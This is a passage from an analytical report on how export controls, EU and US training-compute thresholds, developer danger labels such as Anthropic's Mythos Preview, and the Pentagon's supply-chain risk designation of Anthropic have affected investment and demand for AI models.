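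The timing suggests that Chinese cities rewarded Zhipu for being listed, but the company had raised 3 billion yuan in December 2024, the month before the listing. DeepSeek also released R1 within a week of the listing, and its success set off a rush of Chinese investment in AI. Local governments were already competing to attract AI companies. Nobody has published minutes or letters in which the investors cite the Entity List as a reason for investing.

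Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about $560 million, despite having lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million. Its place on the US Entity List therefore did not stop it from raising capital, but it did give the company a reason to use Chinese hardware. That month, Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips.

Moonshot was similarly reported to be considering a $5 billion flotation in Hong Kong, with help from Western banks, six weeks after the White House official's accusation. In *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, Constantin (2026) points out that the controls had restricted chips but not capital. Investors could judge the quality of Kimi K3 for themselves, without relying on Washington's view of it.

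### Studies of restricted companies

Economists have measured the effects of listing more systematically, though mostly the effects of lost trade. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the return otherwise expected, a combined loss of some $130 billion, evidently because investors expected lost sales. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls.

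Patent studies disagree about the effect of US restrictions on Chinese innovation. Cao, de Nicola, Mattoo and Timmis, in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), found that the restrictions reduced the number and quality of affected firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. Han, Jiang and Mei, in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, used patent citations to measure how far the two countries had separated in each technological field. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and valuations for Chinese firms.

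Both results could be right, because the first concerns restricted companies and the second concerns whole fields, in which unrestricted companies may take over some of the work. Chinese governments have also subsidized patents, so more patents do not necessarily mean more innovation. The lower valuations are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors generally welcome separation from American technology, but they are not a direct test of how investors react to a listing.

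### Did the controls build a rival or hold one back?

Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts think the November rule made chips scarcer in the short term and gave Beijing another incentive to develop its own. Chinese chip makers gain when Nvidia leaves the market, while Chinese model developers have to use fewer or worse chips.

The case that the controls sped up a rival industry is strongest for the chip makers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He wanted permission to sell there, so he had a reason to stress the loss, but Cambricon's revenue and Huawei's plans support his general point. Without the controls, Chinese customers would probably have kept buying from Nvidia, and local designers would have had fewer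 chances to improve their products. It is less clear whether those designers will match Nvidia, because the controls also cover the factory equipment and memory they need.

For model developers, evidence from late 2026 suggests the opposite. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing power. This was an anonymous forecast of a worst case, and a company that wants looser rules has reason to be pessimistic. A longer interval between releases also doesn't translate directly into a longer lag behind American companies. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

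Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, so the chip rules were not the only cause. The new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a quarter of the roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

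## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Chip limits restrict what a developer can buy to train a model, while other laws apply to the model itself. Several of these laws classify models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, California, New York and South Korea have adopted thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. No developer appears to have used the resulting labels to sell a model, although some, such as "dual-use foundation model" and "systemic risk", sound alarming enough to be useful in advertising. France and Germany have pushed the EU to raise its threshold so that their companies face fewer duties.

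### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, which makes 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. This gives a simple estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

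Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half of 10²⁶.

A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips rarely run at their peak, and at a typical 40% of peak speed the total is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 16% above the first estimate. The European Commission lets developers choose either method. The difference matters only for models very close to the threshold.

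When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all of them would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the threshold.

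### What crossing each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
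| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report with each new model and reports of serious incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report a serious incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Risk assessment and mitigation throughout the model's life, with results sent to the government | Took effect in January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

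For models above the threshold, these laws mostly require paperwork and safety work. None of them forbids training or selling such models, so customers keep their access, and a loss of supply could not explain any extra demand.

President Biden's order of October 2023 defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. The training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was a stopgap until the Commerce Department could set better technical conditions. Companies had to report their training plans as well as finished models, but the government did not publish the reports. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that outside researchers estimate used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. By those estimates, no model on the market crossed the threshold while the order was in force, so the label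 "dual-use foundation model" had little chance to attract buyers.

The EU's label has lasted longer. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and classifies it as a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 52* currently gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers are supposed to estimate training compute before they start a large training run.

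A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks. It might show that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but safeguards are generally not a sufficient argument, because a well-guarded model still presents the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

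Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

### The missing EU list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list seems to have appeared by December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) included a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of systemic-risk models.

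Officials have a working idea of which companies qualify. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Outsiders have to guess which models qualify. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* had no official designation for OpenAI's Luna and Sol, and treated them as systemic-risk models because of their size and technical advances.

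The list could be more informative than the ratings behind the old computer controls. An engineer could work out a machine's MTOPS rating from the manufacturer's brochure, but many AI developers keep their training compute secret. A listing would therefore confirm information that customers could not look up, which might matter for a little-known developer. It would add very little for OpenAI or Google, whose models customers can test.

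### How many models have crossed

The best public count comes from the research group Epoch AI, which by mid-2025 had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and couldn't rule out another 22. Of the 33, four were released or announced in 2023, about 17 in 2024 and about a dozen in the first half of 2025. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

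Later figures are mostly forecasts. The figures for early 2027 and 2030 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the figures for 2028 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

| Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (count) | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 2, one of them speculative |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Not given | About 30, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 |
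| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 | 81 |
| 2030 (forecast) | Not given | 235, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 |

The evidence is thin because the count is well over a year old and many of its estimates are rough. When a developer published too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies may well have exceeded that without saying so.

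Still, the EU label conveys less each year, as happened with the MTOPS limits. In 2023 only a handful of models in the world had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 the models above that threshold included Inflection-2, a 2023 model that newer systems had long overtaken.

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and the Act requires it to do so when changes in technology make it necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

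### What developers have advertised and withheld

Developers have boasted about compute. When the start-up Inflection announced its Inflection-2 model in November 2023, it reported using about 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model in the same class as Google's PaLM 2. Huawei compared the compute behind its Pangu Ultra model with that of other models, and Elon Musk's xAI promoted Grok-3 by the enormous number of chips it had used. Each company compared itself with competitors and made no visible use of the legal category. Inflection's announcement came before EU negotiators had agreed on their threshold.

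Other companies disclose as little as possible. OpenAI declined to reveal GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, citing competition and safety. No government had a compute threshold for AI models then, so thresholds cannot have caused that secrecy, though they may now give companies another reason for it. In March 2026, an EU official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including mandatory summaries of their training data (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The complaint was not specifically about compute figures.

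Secrecy also makes avoidance hard to detect. Nvidia published the speeds of its China chips, so anyone could see how closely they fit under the export limits. A similar cluster of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP would be suspicious, but Epoch AI's estimates are too imprecise to reveal one. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates fall just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. The typical error in these estimates is large enough that some of the six may actually be below it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime independently verifies the compute that developers report.

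The two best-known cases of restraint in training compute have explanations other than the legal thresholds. DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the EU threshold, but it was short of advanced chips and had good reason to economise. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its initial training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, when no government was enforcing a 10²⁶ threshold. According to an Epoch AI analyst, GPT-4.5 had also disappointed OpenAI because it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

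DeepSeek's popularity is also evidence against the idea that customers want models from the top compute class. Its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025 with models trained using far less compute than the EU threshold. The EU rules did not apply yet and few users would have known about them, but users evidently cared about the app's answers and the fact that it was free.

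No developer has publicly contested its status under the EU procedure. Some may have done so privately, since the Commission does not have to publish their arguments. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, complaining of legal uncertainty and requirements that went beyond the Act. Meta was objecting to the rules rather than to its status, and it had published the training-compute figure that put Llama 3.1 405B above the threshold.

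### Governments that wanted a higher threshold

France and Germany pushed to raise the EU threshold to lighten the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex. Epoch AI puts two models from Mistral, the leading French developer, above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵, so raising it could free the company from the extra duties. France evidently valued that relief more than any national pride in having a model above the threshold.

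Governments worry about lacking a strong model of their own. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver and LG, to build national models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. A designation might provoke this kind of rivalry, but the government measured the gap by performance and already had leading foreign models to compare with. There is no sign that it treated the absence of a Korean model above 10²⁶ FLOP as a failing in itself.

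### Whether compute identifies dangerous models

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and therefore its risks. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only after some training. Compute is also a single number that outsiders can in principle check against hardware records. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it alongside other metrics, as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. They don't think it measures danger well enough to determine which safeguards a model needs.

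Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds, which she called "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than twenty times as many parameters and was less than a year older.

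The difference in compute is somewhat smaller. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the standard formula Llama 3 8B needed about a fifth of Falcon's compute, not a twentieth. A fivefold reduction in a year is still enough to undermine a fixed threshold quickly.

Epoch AI's tests give some support to each side. Benchmark scores track training compute closely enough to estimate it with an average error of a factor of 2.2, which is tolerable for a filter that separates models differing by factors of ten or a hundred. But DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute. A filter is most likely to miss efficient developers, who may also be the ones a regulator most wants to find.

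Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of new models, combined with other measures of risk. This would keep the thresholds from becoming outdated, a problem Heim and Koessler also recognise, but it would not account for techniques that improve a model without much additional training. The most important of these is using more inference-time compute, the computing a model uses when it answers a question, so that the model can reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best.

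*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one takes this into account. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10²⁴ in one that does enough extra work per answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also treats the problem as serious, but notes that returns eventually level off, and that a model like GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing power. Counting inference in the threshold would be awkward because a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it.

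Distillation creates a different gap. Under the Commission's guidance, a developer that trains a small model on unpublished text from a larger one must count the compute used to generate that text, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company has Llama 3.1 405B write 10 trillion tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just below the EU threshold, although the small model benefits from the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama. If the text is public, the compute used to generate it doesn't count either.

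The EU can designate models below the threshold based on their abilities, but this only partly solves the problem. Officials first have to notice such a model, and a developer that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP isn't expected to notify them. Compute is still useful for finding the largest new models before release, which is the purpose Heim and Koessler had in mind, but the fact that a model is outside the class is becoming poor evidence that it is weak or harmless.

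The US government has tried selecting models by capability rather than training compute. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 applies to "covered frontier models" with a certain level of advanced cyber capability (The Washington Times, 2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to these models, and the order rules out interpreting this as a licence requirement. A capability-based designation would give a buyer more information than a compute figure, because it would reflect what the model can do.

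### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 another executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new term can therefore apply to a simple program that sorts job applications as well as to OpenAI's most powerful model.

A name that applies to every product does not help a buyer choose between them. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 machines were top-class, and an accurate threshold raised the chance that a labelled machine was top-class from 20% to 69%. If officials label all 100, the chance stays at 20%. The new name might still influence how foreign governments see American ambitions, but it gives them no information about how capable any American model is.

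## Danger labels from AI developers, and the Pentagon's label for Anthropic

AI developers also attach danger labels to their own models. They know those models better than any official, so buyers could learn a great deal from their warnings, but they profit when people think a model is powerful. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which had no such interest, called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", but that label did not concern how capable Anthropic's models were. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in cryptography after consulting the US government on what to reveal.

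### GPT-2 and the risk classes of 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It immediately released a version less than a tenth of the full model's size, followed by larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

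The restriction prompted copying. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released their own version of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They could not download the original, so their project was at least partly a denial effect, though the publicity may have drawn them to it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, and the two companies presented the deal as a way to build far more general AI on Microsoft's cloud.

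By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had policies that sorted models into risk classes. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3, which required better protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web and was the first product it treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies called the step a precaution, since neither had established that its model was dangerous enough to belong in its class.

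Both products still went on sale, so customers could respond to the label. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in a lower risk class on the same day as Opus 4, which allows a rough comparison. On OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, customers used Sonnet 4 far more that summer. Opus 4 cost five times as much, so the label probably explains little of the difference.

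Anthropic's revenue growth didn't speed up after the launch either. Annualized revenue rose from about $2 billion at the end of March to $3 billion at the end of May, or 22% a month. It passed $5 billion in August, which works out at about 19% a month. Rapidly growing demand for programming tools could hide a small effect.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Its model card, a document describing its abilities and risks, was 244 pages long. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card without releasing the model commercially.

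Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and two AI competitors, Google and Microsoft. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The first 50 or so organisations with access found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

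The expansion suggests that many organisations wanted the model, but the number admitted is a poor measure of demand because Anthropic chose the members, set security requirements for them, and covered at least some of their use with credits. A count of the organisations that asked for access and did not get it would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not seem to have published one.

The warning also gave software makers a practical reason to want the model. If attackers would soon have something similar, a company needed to find the holes in its own software first, and Mythos Preview was the tool for that. Few earlier cases involved this defensive motive; a bank that read about the dangers of supercomputers, for example, did not need one to protect itself.

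Rivals responded quickly. CSIS reports that other leading AI companies made similar announcements, and OpenAI started its own security effort, Daybreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model was on the market by June and did nearly as well as Anthropic's model on some hacking tests. Such a model takes many months to build, so OpenAI was almost certainly working on these abilities before Anthropic's announcement, though the announcement may have influenced how OpenAI presented them.

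Governments also paid attention. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up over previous frontier models". President Trump's June executive order on frontier models singled out the same cyber abilities that Anthropic had warned about. That month, the US government also issued an export order restricting two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the general public, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

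Investors were already offering Anthropic large sums before its warning. In February 2026 the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By late August Alphabet planned to invest up to $40 billion and Amazon's total commitments had reached $33 billion, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). Google and Amazon Web Services were launch partners in Project Glasswing, so if Mythos Preview influenced their parent companies' decisions, those companies could rely on their own engineers' experience of it instead of trusting Anthropic's warning.

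### Whether the warning was marketing

Critics suspected hype from the start. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* includes one reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped to me", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whose early video about Mythos some people thought too alarmist, described himself in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* as "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities.

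Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

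People who had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were partly right. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and some benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the models. On a harder test, a simulated network called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But Cooling Tower is only a simulation, and Quinn reports that the AI Security Institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

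The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

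Anthropic's warning was therefore good marketing, and what it said about exploitation was substantially true. It was more credible than Apple's tank advertisement because Anthropic gave up sales for a time by withholding the model. It could also influence opinion more than a compute threshold does, because most buyers had no way to test the model. The warning would become less informative over time, since ordinary models would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 if the earlier trend continued.

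### The Pentagon's supply-chain risk label

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept, but Anthropic refused.

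On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026).

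The formal designations followed in early March under two laws. Both let the department exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or tamper with. One law covers tampering only by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers tampering by "any person". Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the two designations separately.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
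|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspended the label | 8 April: court refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge set the label aside | 25 September: court upheld the label, 2–1 |
| What followed | Further appeals possible | 13 October: Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

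The California judge found the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and treated it as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The Washington court thought the company had lost its place because it refused an essential contract term. The majority held that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude, within the meaning of the 2018 law, by training restrictions into each new version, even if its intentions were good. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, on the legal site Lawfare, that he expected the full court to rehear the case.

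In practice, the restriction was much narrower than Hegseth first announced, and it did not affect ordinary consumers. Government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

### Why more people used Claude

Consumer demand for Claude rose sharply during the dispute. *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?* (Battelle, 2026) reports that Claude was the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States on 3 March. Claude had already entered the top ten in February after Anthropic advertised it during the Super Bowl, but downloads accelerated when the dispute peaked. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, according to TechCrunch. Consumers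 kept their access, so the denial effect cannot explain the rise.

Sympathy probably explains much of that first surge. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Sensor Tower estimated that people deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Those users were evidently protesting, since nothing in the news suggested that ChatGPT had become less capable. Curiosity could explain the rest, because the dispute brought Claude to the attention of many people who had never tried it.

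Sympathy is a weaker explanation for what happened later. 鞭牛士Bianews reports the research firm AppMagic's estimates of consumer spending in the two companies' phone apps. The January figure for ChatGPT below is calculated from its 28% growth.

| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $7.5 million | $97.2 million | 13-fold |
| ChatGPT | About $244 million | $312.2 million | 28% |

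These figures leave out web subscriptions and business contracts, but within them Claude accounted for about 45% of the revenue growth of the ten largest AI apps over those six months. These users paid, although anyone who only wanted to make a political point could have downloaded the app for free.

The share of new users still using Claude's website after six months rose from 25% to 45%, and only 0.46% of visits came from paid advertising, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. In South Korea, where few people would have had a stake in an American contract dispute, Claude had the fastest revenue growth of any generative AI app on the iPhone between January and early June, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 '클로드' 성장세, 韓 AI 앱 매출 2위⋯챗GPT 추격*. The protest did no lasting damage to ChatGPT, which reached one billion monthly app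 users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

Most plausibly, the dispute brought in new users, who stayed because they liked the product. Anthropic also released better models during those months, and it announced Mythos Preview the day before the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's label. From April onwards, usage figures cannot separate the effects of the two labels from each other or from those of ordinary improvements in Claude.

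Some people may have learned about Claude's quality from the dispute. News reports said the military had used Claude in its January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. A reader could reasonably infer that the military found Claude useful and hard to replace. But the evidence for that was the military's earlier use of Claude, which the risk label only helped to publicise.

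Businesses may have reacted differently from consumers. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It said this while suing the government, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. In April the appeals court accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges called the financial risk "relatively contained", as quoted by MeriTalk. A defence contractor had good reason to avoid Claude even for permitted work if it feared offending its largest customer.

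### The December 2026 warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement, which withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer federal standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

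The alarm had begun more than a week earlier, with rumours that AI was about to break encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two quantum-resistant methods, but cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused the company of scaremongering, and Bode (2026), in *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk*, dismissed the affair as another hype cycle. Both wrote on 1 December, before the government had confirmed anything. The weaknesses described in the joint statement are unrelated to the ones Anthropic published.

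The government's involvement made the warning harder to dismiss. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to the new standards and referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. Eight large technology companies supported the call. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that one official notice that day described "a significant threat" while another found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that by Saturday an American official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

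Investors mostly favoured companies that sell defences. In early trading on 3 December, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare rose by between 8.5% and 11%, while bitcoin, which depends on older cryptography, fell by more than 12%, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns of encryption* (2026). MarketWatch did not report a gain for Anthropic. These movements came two days before the joint statement, so they were a response to the NSA's warning and the rumours. The statement lifted bitcoin from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but the price fell back by mid-afternoon.

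CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) attributes much of the fear to the lack of detail, which left people imagining that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Naming the algorithm would have let most of them check whether they were at risk, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

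Even without a name, the statement could help a rival laboratory. Two companies made the discoveries separately, which suggests that finding such weaknesses does not require one company's secret technique. The companies also narrowed the search by ruling out the new standards, because a few older methods protect most internet traffic. Bostrom described this kind of attention effect. The companies evidently expected others to be looking too, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

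## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two AI models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, and the order lasted 18 days. American businesses were slow to adopt the restricted model once it returned, and foreign governments mostly talked about the danger of depending on American suppliers. These reactions contrast with some commentators' suggestion that the order was as good as any advertisement for a company about to sell shares to the public.

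### From release to withdrawal

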